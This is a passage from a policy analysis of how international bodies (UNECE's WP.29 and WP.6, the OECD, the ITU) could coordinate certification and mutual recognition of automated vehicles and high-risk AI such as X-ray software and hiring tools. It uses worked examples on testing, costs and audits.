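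The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation can cover thousands of situations that would be too dangerous to stage with real people. But it is only useful if it matches reality, so the regulation sets credibility criteria for virtual tests. If the minibus stops in ten metres on the track but eight in simulation, the simulated results make it look safer than it is. A draft guidance document on GlobalAutoRegs describes confirmatory tests that the authority can use to check the firm's claims.

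Before granting approval, the authority must also be satisfied that the factory can build every minibus to the approved design. The firm then certifies that each vehicle it sells is identical to that design. Norway has to accept the driving system's approval without repeating any of this work. Other UN regulations cover parts such as brakes and lights, and WP.29 amended about 90 of them in June so that they also work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. Norwegian traffic law still determines where a minibus may carry passengers without a driver.

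Norway is relying heavily on assessors in Japan, who may have to judge whether the minibus obeys Norwegian traffic rules and copes with Norwegian roads. A Norwegian official would know more about both. When Switzerland asked about the draft's paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities, Britain's delegate replied that it applied only to the authority that grants an approval, not to one that receives it. The treaty allows a regulation to include special provisions on recognition, which could in principle deal with local differences in rules and roads.

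### Monitoring and withdrawal

Once the minibuses are on the road, the firm must monitor them continuously and report critical and significant occurrences. Each vehicle carries a data storage system that records safety-relevant information, so investigators can find out whether the automated system was driving before a crash and how it behaved.

Suppose Norwegian inspectors conclude that the minibus often fails to give way to cyclists. Norway informs the Japanese authority, which must immediately tell all the other parties and make sure that the firm corrects the fault. Until the firm does so, Norway and any other party may ban the sale and use of the minibus. If the firm has not corrected the fault within three months, Japan must suspend or withdraw the approval. Japan can extend the deadline by up to three months, unless another country that applies the regulation objects.

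A repeated failure to yield is fairly easy to demonstrate, but a poor overall safety record is harder to prove, for the same reason that a good one is. Suppose the Norwegian minibuses injure three people over 2 million kilometres, where careful human drivers would have injured one on average. Vehicles exactly as safe as those drivers would still injure three or more people about 8% of the time by chance. It would be reasonable for the Japanese authority to ask for more evidence and for Norway to keep its ban in place meanwhile.

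Manufacturers can also choose where to apply, which again creates a risk of venue shopping. If one authority accepts a weak safety case, all the others have to accept its approval. The 1958 Agreement offers some protection, because any country that applies a regulation can demand a copy of the information on which another based its decision. Norway could use this to discover a careless assessment, but only if its officials have time to read the information.

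WP.29 is also writing guidance to help authorities interpret the rules in the same way. WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, received a revised version in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance cannot add obligations, so an authority could depart from it without breaking the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in October the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation itself, including more uniform audits of safety management and an emergency recovery plan for faults that affect a whole fleet. One bad software update can make thousands of vehicles dangerous at once, a problem that hardly arises with human drivers.

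*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology". That seems right, because the Commission was proposing amendments almost four months before the regulation could take effect.

### The United States and China

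The two countries outside the recognition system are also the leading robotaxi markets. Together they had about 8,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in the Straits Times article. Both voted for the rules under the 1998 Agreement, but neither has to accept Japan's or Germany's approval of a vehicle.

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, asked the public in January 2026 whether the draft UN regulation was technically sound, whether it conflicted with American safety standards and how it might affect innovation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that after a vote, each country is expected to start incorporating some or all of the text, or to explain in writing why it cannot. Under the treaty, the United States must put the rule through its own rulemaking process and try to decide quickly. If it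 has not decided by 24 June 2027, it must report on its progress within 60 days and then every year, but there is no penalty for continued delay.

If the United States adopts the rules, it will probably fit them into its system of self-certification. An American manufacturer would then prepare a safety case but would not need an authority to approve it before selling the vehicle. NHTSA also has older rules to adapt. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a separate research project in which the agency examined how 81 federal standards apply to new vehicle designs, particularly those with automated driving.

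An American company can still use the 1958 system by applying to an approval authority in a member country. The approval would open the markets of all the countries that apply the regulation, but not the United States, where the company doesn't need an approval. A Norwegian company has no equivalent route into the United States, where it has to comply with American standards and certify its vehicles itself.

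China has moved faster. On 30 July 2026, the day the UN sent out its notice, China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. It covers both systems that can ask a person to take over and systems that don't need anyone to take over within their set conditions. If the person doesn't respond to a request, the vehicle must reach a state of minimal risk on its own, changing lanes if necessary.

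China helped write the UN text as a vice-chair of GRVA (Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026)). Its delegate told GRVA that China's national rule builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions to fit the country's regulatory system (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). The Japanese firm could therefore reuse much of its safety case in China, which would save preparation, as the shared requirements do in the first section's cost table. It would still have to satisfy the extra provisions and undergo a second assessment to obtain a Chinese decision.

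### The AI inside the vehicle

Regulation 185 takes a "technology neutral" approach, according to Siddartha Khastgir, a vehicle safety professor quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Its basic standard is the same whether engineers wrote the driving rules by hand or trained a neural network on video. Governments therefore do not have to rewrite the regulation whenever the technology changes, but authorities must work out how to examine a neural network.

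WP.29 has moved slowly on AI. Its working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, began work on the subject in December 2020 and by late 2023 had drafted a resolution with principles and definitions. Canada and the European Commission saw no need to endorse a text that would keep changing, while the carmakers' association wanted an official text to build on. The result, in June 2024, was a document of "considerations", summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). The document recommends that manufacturers validate AI systems before use and that updates to an AI function should not significantly change anything an authority has certified unless certification resumes.

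In March 2025 Britain and Germany proposed a separate working group on AI. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), they warned that manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, while the bodies that test and approve vehicles "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how firms develop such AI. This was the two governments' assertion, not a survey finding, but both countries have their own approval authorities and had little reason to exaggerate what those authorities didn't know.

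WP.29 set up the group to review existing research and standards and write guidance on good practice. The EU's representative insisted that this should not prejudge whether countries later wanted binding rules. A year later, several delegations accepted that the one-year plan had been too ambitious, and WP.29 revised the group's mandate. Sweden's delegate pointed out that authorities would still need to know how to assess the use of AI.

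The group's first consolidated draft, dated May 2026, sorts the risks into six categories: the whole system, its specification, the model and its training, data, testing, and operation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it suggests ways to manage each risk but describes them as illustrative. For the minibus, a data risk might be that nearly all the training video came from Japanese cities in summer. The draft can remind an auditor to ask about this, but its illustrative practices do not settle how much Norwegian winter video would be enough.

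So the first approvals under Regulation 185 may come before authorities have agreed on how to audit the vehicles' AI. Authorities can still measure some behaviour directly. For example, a track test shows whether the minibus stops within ten metres, whatever software is driving it. But for rare situations that no test included, they have to rely on the firm's account of how it built and trained the system, so the lack of an agreed audit method matters more there.

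### What made agreement possible, and whether hiring or credit could follow

Existing law already settled who would recognise whom, how to vote and how to withdraw an approval, so negotiators had to agree only on the rules for driverless vehicles. Even so, NHTSA says GRVA spent about five years on the drafts, and Canada's delegate traced the work back a decade. All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports two years of intensive negotiation at the end.

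Hiring and credit systems have no such treaty, and they cannot use the 1958 Agreement because it covers only wheeled vehicles and their parts. Any single party can block a change to the treaty's own text by objecting.

WP.29 also dealt with one kind of product, and with regulators who had approved vehicles for decades. The minibus exported to Oslo is the same as the one sold in Osaka. The hiring tool from the first section varies more, because each employer may give it different criteria and a different pool of applicants, so regulators would learn less about how it behaves in use by approving the basic design. Most countries also have no authority that approves recruitment software before sale. Lending is better covered, because banks have specialist supervisors, who in many countries already examine the models that lenders use.

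Governments largely agree that a dangerous vehicle is one that injures people, and police usually record those injuries. Governments also accept a careful human driver as a benchmark. A careful human recruiter would be a much worse benchmark for AI hiring tools. An employer that hires 50 of 1,000 applicants learns how those 50 perform but nothing about how the other 950 would have performed, so when a tool rejects good candidates, there is no equivalent of a crash to investigate.

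Lenders at least find out whether their borrowers repay, although not whether the applicants they rejected would have. Disagreement about lending models is more about fairness. Suppose a model predicts defaults equally well for two ethnic groups, but a lender using it refuses 30% of applicants from one group and 15% from the other because their incomes differ. One country's regulator may treat that as discrimination and another's as prudent lending, and further testing would not resolve their disagreement.

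Enforcement is also easier for vehicles. A country can refuse to register a minibus that lacks an approval, whereas an employer can rent a hiring tool from abroad through a web browser without officials noticing. Carmakers, who sell the same models in many countries, also wanted common rules. Their association welcomed the drafts as a bridge between the two treaties and asked for more harmonisation.

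The X-ray software from the previous section is more like the minibus than the hiring tool. Specialist regulators already require approval before it can be sold, and they agree that missing a tumour is bad. But no equivalent of the 1958 Agreement covers it, and the EU–US annex on medical devices never worked.

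## How could the OECD coordinate AI certification?

The OECD could require its members to accept each other's test results for high-risk AI systems, while letting each government decide what to allow on its own market. It has run a system like this for chemicals since 1981. It has the legal power to create one for AI, but AI mostly lacks agreed tests and inspected laboratories. Nobody appears to have proposed such an OECD system for AI, so the case for it here is inferred from the one for chemicals.

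### What the OECD can make binding

The OECD's founding treaty, *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), allows it to make binding Decisions and non-binding Recommendations. Members adopt both by mutual agreement, with one vote each. Any member can block a Decision by voting against it, but a member that abstains lets the others adopt it and is not bound by it. If 36 of the 38 members wanted a Decision on AI testing, the other two could abstain, and the Decision would bind only the 36.

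A Decision also binds a country only once it has completed its own constitutional procedures. A government that needs its parliament's approval could vote for a Decision and remain unbound for years. In the meantime, the other members can agree to apply the Decision provisionally among themselves.

OECD Recommendations such as the AI Principles carry "great moral force", according to the OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data*. A new Recommendation could ask governments to use the same test methods for AI hiring tools, but an authority could still refuse a foreign test report without breaking a legal obligation.

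### One test, many decisions

Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell a new pesticide in Canada and Brazil, and a laboratory in Japan has studied how toxic it is to fish. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires both countries to accept the study if the laboratory followed the OECD's test method and rules on laboratory practice.

A country that accepts the study can still reject the pesticide. Canada might ban it because of the results, while Brazil allows it away from rivers. Each country also decides which studies to require. If Canada requires a study on bees that Japan doesn't, the company has to supply it, but any other country in the system that requires the same study must then accept it.

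The OECD has more than 160 test guidelines, which cover subjects such as physical properties, effects on health and the environment, and pesticide residues in food. A government often leads work on a new guideline by offering a test it already uses. Experts from governments, industry, universities and animal-welfare groups then help revise it until the members agree. The list changes almost every year. In 2012 the OECD Council, in which all members sit, added two guidelines, updated seven, corrected one and deleted seven. Since 2018 the Council has let a specialist committee make these changes, because they are purely technical.

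Only the duty to accept data is binding. The Decision recommends that countries use the guidelines in their own testing. Canada could therefore keep a different fish test for its own laboratories, but it could not reject the Japanese study for using the OECD test.

### Checking the laboratories and their inspectors

A shared method is of little use if laboratories apply it carelessly or invent results, so the OECD's Principles of Good Laboratory Practice set out how a laboratory must plan, carry out and record a study. A single study director signs a written plan before the work starts and takes responsibility for the final report. Quality-assurance staff who have no part in the study inspect the work. If someone corrects a figure, the original must stay legible, with the date, the reason and a signature or initials beside it. The laboratory must also identify the batch it tested and, except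 in short studies, keep a sample. With these records, a Canadian official who doubts a number can have it traced back to the original measurement.

Governments have to check that laboratories obey these rules, and since 1989 they have had to do this by inspecting test facilities and auditing individual studies. According to a Government of Canada manual, the 1989 act also limited the duty to accept data to countries that set up a monitoring authority. If Canada has good reason to doubt a laboratory in Japan, it can ask the Japanese authority whether the laboratory complies.

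Inspectors from other countries also evaluate each national inspection programme on site every ten years, as OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* describes. A working party of government experts then discusses the inspectors' report and agrees on recommendations. A similar report might have eased the dispute over electrical safety under the 1998 EU–US agreement.

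Enforcement is weaker. If a country refuses a study that meets the conditions, a company can tell the OECD's staff but cannot take the country to an OECD court. The OECD relies on peer pressure, which seems to work reasonably well among chemicals regulators who meet several times a year and need each other's cooperation.

### How non-members join

Non-members have been able to join the chemicals system since 1997. A country first joins provisionally and must accept data from existing participants, although they don't have to accept its data. Meanwhile, it builds an inspection programme, and its officials attend meetings and observe evaluations in other countries. Three experts then evaluate the programme on site. If the evaluation is favourable, the Council can invite the country to become a full participant, with the same rights and obligations under the system as OECD members. Argentina,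 Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have all become full participants this way.

OECD rules require countries to accept another country's test data only for the types of product its inspectors cover. If they cover pesticides but not cosmetics, no one has to accept its data on cosmetics. The same applies to OECD members, some of which have no evaluated inspection programme. AI certification could work the same way, so that other countries accepted Thai tests of facial recognition, for example, before Thailand had anyone able to inspect tests of medical software.

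### What sharing data saves

The OECD's latest estimate, from 2019, is that its chemicals programme saves €309.5 million a year after costs. About two-thirds of the gross savings come from pesticides. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* shows the calculation:

- Companies introduced 11 new pesticides a year and spent about €21.5 million on testing each one, or €236.5 million in total.
- They sold each pesticide in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. Without the system, the 2.5 regions beyond the first might have demanded new tests.
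- From a survey of companies, the OECD estimated that each of these regions would have rejected 35% of the data.
- The saving is therefore 2.5 × 35% × €236.5 million, or €206.9 million.

Similar calculations gave €61 million for biocides, such as disinfectants, and €45 million for new industrial chemicals. The OECD then subtracted €8.4 million for its own costs and for the time and travel of people who attend its meetings.

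The 35% is the weakest figure because it estimates what would happen without the system and comes from companies that benefit from the system. At 20%, the saving on pesticides would fall to €118 million. The OECD considers its figure conservative, since countries would probably reject more data produced by unfamiliar methods. Its cost estimate also leaves out national inspectors and the laboratories' own spending on compliance. But the estimated savings are 38 times the costs it counted, and they exclude the benefit of reaching the market sooner, so the system very probably saves more than it costs.

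Nearly all of the savings go to companies. Governments save only about €2.2 million a year by sharing pesticide reviews, and a government still needs roughly two person-years to assess the data on a new pesticide.

The same would be true of AI. Suppose the maker of the X-ray software wants to sell it in five countries, and testing it costs €200,000. Without data sharing, each country after the first would reject 35% of the results. Sharing data would therefore save 4 × 35% × €200,000, or €280,000. The maker of the hiring tool would gain much less, because it would still have to pay for all five independent reviews in the first section's example.

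### An AI version, part by part

The closest published idea is "ethical disclosure by default". *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an economic critique of the law, takes it from earlier work on standards. AI providers would have to supply a standard set of test results and documents, and local decision-makers would set the ethical requirements. Like the chemicals system, this separates evidence from judgement. However, it would rely on technical standards, and would neither require governments to accept foreign results nor set up a network of inspected laboratories.

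| Part of the system | Chemicals | High-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed test methods | Over 160 guidelines | Joint trials, mainly on general-purpose models |
| Laboratory rules | Good Laboratory Practice | Proposals; general rules for laboratories |
| Inspection | National monitoring authorities | Accreditation bodies, with little AI expertise |
| Peer evaluation | On-site visit every ten years | Among accreditation bodies, but not specific to AI |
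| Duty to accept results | 1981 Decision | None |

Governments have begun to practise testing AI together. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, a language model made by Meta. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model. The institutes wanted to learn how to run joint tests, so they met weekly and documented the choices each team made. A later exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea among the other participants.

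Neither exercise produced a test that a medical regulator could use. An OECD guideline for testing AI tumour detection would have to specify how many X-rays to use, which patients they should come from, how doctors establish whether a tumour is present, and how to report errors. According to *AI Standards for Global Impact*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, laboratories' protocols for deeper safety tests are rarely compatible, and even translating between their terms is slow and error-prone.

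The laboratory rules would be easier to adapt. For instance, a signed plan would stop a laboratory from repeating a test until the product passed. An unreliable tool with a 50% chance of passing each time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. An AI laboratory would therefore have to set the number of runs in advance and report every one, along with the software version and its settings.

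*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) recommends a similar arrangement for general-purpose AI models in the EU. A group of experts would publish standards for reproducible tests, approve outside evaluators and review those evaluators periodically. This oversight is based on the American board that supervises the auditors of listed companies. The recommendation covers only the EU and a different kind of AI, but the group's tasks would be much the same as those of a chemicals inspectorate.

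Accreditation bodies could carry out the inspections for high-risk uses, since they already examine laboratories and certifiers. The government institutes that test models have more technical knowledge. Eleven jurisdictions have such institutes, according to Lee Tiedrich's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), an article on the OECD's AI website. But an institute that tests products should not also inspect testing laboratories, because it would be judging its own work or its competitors'.

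Accreditation bodies also evaluate each other through two international networks, ILAC and IAF. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries on AI governance, counts membership of these networks as one sign that a country can take part in recognising AI certificates across borders. Membership alone is weak evidence, because a body may have qualified by supervising laboratories that test drinking water, and its peers may never have checked whether it can judge a test for bias in an AI system.

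No OECD act obliges a government to accept foreign test results for AI. The nearest suggestion, in *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025), is that the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI institute align how they measure risks from AI models so that each can recognise the other's measurements. This would involve only two authorities and would probably be voluntary.

### Where AI differs from a pesticide

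The X-ray software may change after it is tested, whereas a pesticide sold in Canada next year will be the same substance that the Japanese laboratory tested. According to the ITU publication, AI models now change weekly, so annual certificates soon go out of date. If a full test takes six weeks and the company releases a new version every month, hospitals will be using a newer version by the time the report appears.

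A chemical sample can decay in storage, but a laboratory can keep an exact copy of software and record its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if any part of the file does. A Canadian regulator could then confirm that hospitals are using the version in the report. The OECD guideline could also prescribe a short test for every update, perhaps on 1,000 X-rays overnight, and a full test if the results changed by more than a set amount. These checks would not work for a hiring tool that sends applications over the internet to another company's model, because the tool's maker may have no copy of the model and may not know when it changes.

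Another difference is that companies can train AI on the test itself. The OECD publishes its chemical test methods for free, and a company can't make its pesticide less toxic by reading them. But a company that obtains the test X-rays can train its software on them and get a score that overstates how well the software will do in a hospital. The OECD could publish the method and keep the X-rays secret. Laboratories in different countries would then need separate secret collections of equal difficulty, and someone would have to check that the collections were equally hard by running the same software on all of them.

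Test results also depend on where people use the system. The chemicals Decision covers non-clinical studies, such as those on animals, cells and soil, so it avoids much of the difficulty of comparing patients in different countries. But tests of medical AI use patient data, and tests of a hiring tool depend on the applicants' language and careers.

Sharing data can deal with some of these differences better than sharing certificates. Suppose the X-ray software finds 96% of tumours in images from new scanners and 85% in images from old ones. In Country A, where 90% of images come from new scanners, it would find about 95% overall. In Country B, where only 30% do, it would find about 88%. If both countries require 90%, the software passes in Country A but fails in Country B. A certificate from Country A wouldn't show this, but Country B could calculate its own rate, without repeating the test,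 from a report that gave separate results for each type of scanner.

Country B can make this correction only for differences that the laboratory measured. If the laboratory tested the hiring tool only in Castilian Spanish, Costa Rica would need to demand a local test as well, just as Canada can demand its study on bees. The freedom to demand local tests also offers some protection against a flawed shared test, because any country that noticed a gap could ask for more evidence. But if every country demanded many extra tests, companies would lose most of the savings.

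A more basic problem is that tests for bias and robustness are immature. If regulators must accept a study but may interpret it freely, they gain little unless they agree on what it measures. This is a reason to begin with tasks that have clear right answers, such as finding tumours or matching faces, and to leave hiring for later.

### Narrow membership and the need for consensus

China does not belong to the OECD. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an early proposal for a global AI body, argued that the OECD could become the undisputed centre of AI policy only if it found a way to represent the whole international community. The OECD has a similar concern about chemicals because production is shifting to non-member countries.

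The seven non-members in the chemicals system are a good but partial reply. They include India and Brazil, which shows that large countries will accept OECD rules if their laboratories gain access to foreign markets. But only seven have joined in almost three decades, and China is not among them. Even non-members that participate fully have no vote on the OECD Council, so India could help run an AI certification system without being able to vote on the Decision that created it. A country with no AI laboratories would have even less reason to join, because it would have to accept foreign data and would have none to offer in return, though it would still get evidence that it couldn't afford to produce.

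The other objection is that consensus would be hard to reach. The OECD warns that agreement on chemical methods may take longer as the issues become more complex and more countries take part, and AI has both problems. Members also had broadly the same approach to assessing chemicals when they built the system, but they disagree about whether most AI needs to be assessed at all.

That disagreement may matter less than it seems, because the chemicals Decision obliges countries to accept data "for purposes of assessment", and a country that does not assess a product does not have to accept data about it. Under a similar Decision on AI, the United States would not have to start certifying hiring tools. The FDA would not have to let a European body approve medical software either, the kind of concession that defeated the medical devices annex of 1998. American laboratories could have their results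 accepted in Europe if the US government set up an inspection programme that passed peer evaluation. A government opposed to AI regulation might still dislike paying for such a programme, but it could abstain and let the other members adopt the Decision.

Consensus also gives small members a say in the tests. Costa Rica, an OECD member, has the same vote as the United States, so it could refuse to support a Decision until the test guidelines covered the Spanish its job applicants write.

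This would be slow. The OECD began its work on chemicals in 1971 with a few known hazards, such as mercury. It took ten years to reach the Decision on data and another eight to require national inspections. Negotiators on AI could copy much of the legal text and many of the laboratory rules, but would still need a first set of test methods that regulators trusted. The OECD attributes part of its success with chemicals to starting narrowly and expanding gradually. For AI, that could mean starting with one guideline for one kind of medical software. Laboratories in a few member countries would try out the guideline on the same product before anyone had to accept the results.

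## How could the UN coordinate AI certification?

The UN already offers model rules for products that contain AI, and its telecommunications agency, the ITU, writes standards for testing AI. Both are voluntary, and no government appears to have used the model rules to accept a foreign certificate. To require countries to accept AI certificates, the UN would need a new treaty, either a framework convention with technical protocols or the charter of a new agency. Neither seems to be under negotiation.

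| Option, from lightest to heaviest | Who decides | What binds | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rules | Each regulator that adopts them | Nothing | A UNECE template and declaration |
| Shared standards and tests | Members of the ITU, ISO and IEC | Nothing directly, but WTO law favours international standards | Hundreds of AI standards, few agreed tests |
| Links between existing schemes | The organisations that run them | Nothing | A yearly UN meeting and a small UN lab |
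| Framework convention with protocols | Countries that ratify | The convention, and each protocol a country joins | Nothing at the UN |
| Specialised agency | Its member countries | Whatever its charter makes binding | Nothing for AI |

### Model rules for products that contain AI

UNECE, which hosts the vehicle forum WP.29, also has a working party on general product regulation, WP.6. In October 2024, WP.6 set out its model rules in UNECE's *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence* (2024). The rules are a "common regulatory arrangement", a template that regulators in any UN country can adopt to make their requirements more alike. The template covers products and services whose makers can update the AI after sale, including the X-ray software and arguably the hiring tool, but excludes driverless vehicles and autonomous weapons.

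The template has three levels of risk.

| Risk | Description | Suggested assessment |
|---|---|---|
| High | Could directly harm health, safety or fundamental rights | Independent third party |
| Limited | Could affect safety | Supplier's own declaration |
| Low | Does not use personal data "and/or influence human beings" | None, or at most a supplier's declaration |

The hiring tool would be high-risk under these definitions because it can affect applicants' rights. WP.6 therefore suggests an outside assessor for it, while the EU AI Act lets the maker assess it. But WP.6 says only that governments "might consider" each type of assessment, so the EU could adopt the template without changing its law. The risk levels also leave gaps. An app that recommends songs uses personal data and influences what people listen to, so it is not low-risk, but it doesn't affect anyone's safety. Two countries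 could therefore adopt the same template and still classify the app differently.

WP.6 argues that complying with a standard cannot prove an AI system safe, because assessors cannot look inside the system and it may behave differently in similar conditions. It recommends testing by scenario instead. The assessor identifies what could go wrong, lists the situations the system may face, estimates how often each harm would occur and how severe it would be, and tests the most likely and most dangerous situations. The regulator has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

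The choice of scenarios matters, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose hospitals run the X-ray software on 19,000 images from fixed scanners and 1,000 from portable ones, and 2% of the images from each type contain a tumour. If the software misses 5% of the tumours in fixed-scanner images and 40% of those in portable-scanner images, it misses 19 tumours in the first group and 8 in the second. Portable scanners then account for 5% of the images but about 30% of the missed tumours, and a small random test sample might include hardly any portable-scanner images with tumours.

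WP.6 wants regular, compulsory, independent audits of products after they are sold, especially high-risk ones. Governments would approve pass-or-fail criteria, recall products that fail and alert other countries to critical faults. These criteria seem to conflict with WP.6's doubts about standards, but a regulator could reconcile the two by judging a product's results. For example, it could require tumour-detection software to find at least 90% of tumours in a new set of images from each type of scanner.

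Under one clause, which comes close to mutual recognition, a regulator that adopts the template signals that it accepts third-party assessments of a product's AI based on the same principles, whether or not a mutual recognition agreement exists. But WP.6 does not specify which assessors qualify, who supervises them or how to suspend a careless one. Disagreement over such questions caused the electrical safety annex of the 1998 EU–US agreement to fail. Adopting the template also does not allow a medical regulator to waive its own country's law.

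WP.6 also wrote a short declaration for regulators to sign. Signatories pledge to adopt the template, share data and lessons, and propose examples for particular products, which might eventually support mutual recognition. When UNECE launched the declaration, it described the approach as non-binding and planned projects on medical devices, electrical appliances or toys.

There is little sign that governments took up the offer. After a session in September 2025, WP.6's secretary, Lance Thompson, wrote to its experts that an agency could now sign without committing its whole government, and strongly encouraged them to consider it. He named no signatory, and the easier terms suggest that few agencies, if any, had signed. WP.6 now holds formal sessions only every two years, and the next is in 2027. A small country writing its first AI rules could still save work by copying the template, which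 it can do without asking anyone.

### Standards and tests from the ITU, ISO and IEC

The ITU's members include almost every government, while ISO and IEC are independent associations of national standards organisations. Their standards are voluntary, but WTO law gives them some weight. If the three bodies agreed on a test for X-ray software, a government that wrote a different one might have to explain why.

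They began in July 2025 with the International AI Standards Exchange, a day of meetings in Geneva, and the launch of a shared database of AI standards. ITU's *Year in review 2025* (2025) reported more than 700 entries. According to Onoe (2026), in *AI for Good 2026*, the database now draws on seven organisations. In December 2025 the ITU, ISO and IEC made a joint commitment in Seoul to develop AI standards for everyone's benefit. The database helps committees avoid duplicating standards, but the maker of the X-ray software needs to know which standards a foreign regulator will accept.

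At the 2025 summit, a workshop group with conformity assessment in its title called for work on test environments, data requirements and reproducibility, and on broader risks such as the misuse of AI in cyberattacks or biology. It proposed reports mapping existing standards for AI testing, and discussions to prepare new ones. Judging by the priorities and proposals in the ITU's report, its work did not extend to recognising certificates. Reproducibility is a sensible place to start, since regulators are unlikely to rely on foreign tests without it.

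The ITU has since adopted a standard for assessing a different kind of AI. *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) covers models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* describes it as a general framework of criteria and procedures. The standard may help a company choose a model to build a hiring tool on, but it does not test whether the finished tool ranks applicants fairly.

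The ITU held two workshops on testing in July 2026. Future Ethics' *UN AI for Good 2026* (2026) lists methods and worldwide benchmarks for foundation models on the agenda for 8 July. On 10 July, participants discussed how to check that AI systems keep working well in use and how AI could write and run tests. RCC's *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026), from a group of communications authorities in former Soviet states, reports that Russian researchers presented a shared test environment for Central Asia. ITU's *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting* (2026) records the workshop's main conclusion, that the ITU should continue to develop standards for reliable and measurable AI. The committee that met the following week began work on a framework for AI testing. Only registered users can see the workshop's full outcomes (ITU, 2026), so laboratories outside the ITU's membership cannot easily build on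 them.

The ITU also has a small conformity assessment programme that could be more useful than further workshops. A steering committee selects ITU standards suitable for testing and appoints experts, recently including one from the World Health Organization (WHO) for two standards on safe listening. It also keeps a database of laboratories, which listed 16 in July 2026. In June the ITU signed an agreement with Global Accreditation Cooperation, which has replaced ILAC and IAF as its partner for accreditation.

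Medical AI could follow the same pattern, with the WHO supplying specialists in X-ray diagnosis, the ITU publishing the test method and accreditors checking the laboratories. But 16 laboratories are very few for the whole world, and no country has to accept a laboratory's results just because the ITU lists that laboratory.

Standards bodies may also be too slow for the newest AI. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* associates them with "trailing-edge" work, meaning management and process standards for well-established problems. It suggests using the ITU's focus groups, which explore subjects before formal standardisation begins. According to CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents*, one such group on AI agents planned its first meeting for November 2026 and will study security benchmarks and continuous assessment. Slowness matters less for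 tumour detection, which will be much the same task in five years.

### Connecting the schemes that exist

UN officials currently favour linking existing schemes over building a new one. In April 2026 Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called the Global Dialogue a "dialogue of dialogues", according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The closing session has the same name in the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Under this approach, the UN would bring together the people who run national, regional and industry schemes and help them make those schemes compatible.

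Chatham House suggests that small coalitions develop common evaluation methods and "translation keys" between different regulatory systems, so that companies would not have to duplicate certification. A key could be a table showing which document required in one country meets a requirement in another. Suppose five countries each ask the maker of the hiring tool for 40 documents, and 25 of these are equivalent everywhere. The firm would write 25 shared documents and 15 more for each country, or 100 in all instead of 200, but each country would still decide separately whether to certify the tool.

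Chatham House compares the approach to the UN's climate panel, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the WHO. The climate panel is a fair comparison, but ICAO and the WHO are treaty organisations that can adopt rules, which the Dialogue cannot.

The UN set up the AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia, with Spanish support, to work on the practical side of AI governance. *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* (UN ODET, the UN's digital technology office, 2026) announced a white paper that maps existing AI governance and gives governments options for cooperation. Chatham House reports that the Lab's proposals include shared incident reporting and crisis protocols, which would be useful even without mutual recognition. If an update made the X-ray software miss tumours in one country, a report in a common format could prompt hospitals elsewhere to check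 their own copies that day. But the Lab's papers give the views of the contributing experts and don't commit the UN or any government.

Others want more definite results from the Dialogue. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) lists a "Regulatory Interoperability Mechanism" among six results to deliver over the first two meetings. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, call for a common UN safety baseline built from existing frameworks. They also want a few countries to run joint trials, as financial regulators already do through the Global Financial Innovation Network.

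People who agree on "interoperability" may mean different things by it. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, summarise a discussion in which one participant wanted to reserve the word for systems that exchange information, and said laws could at most be compatible. Faveri and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include the consistency and overlap of rules. The narrower use is safer for certification, because five countries can adopt one format for reporting how a hiring tool treats men and women and still disagree about how large a difference the law should allow.

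Translation keys also need updating, because countries keep changing their AI laws. The Dialogue is poorly suited to this work. Its mandate currently covers only one more meeting (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Chatham House would give the job to the UN's digital technology office, which has permanent staff.

### A framework convention with technical protocols

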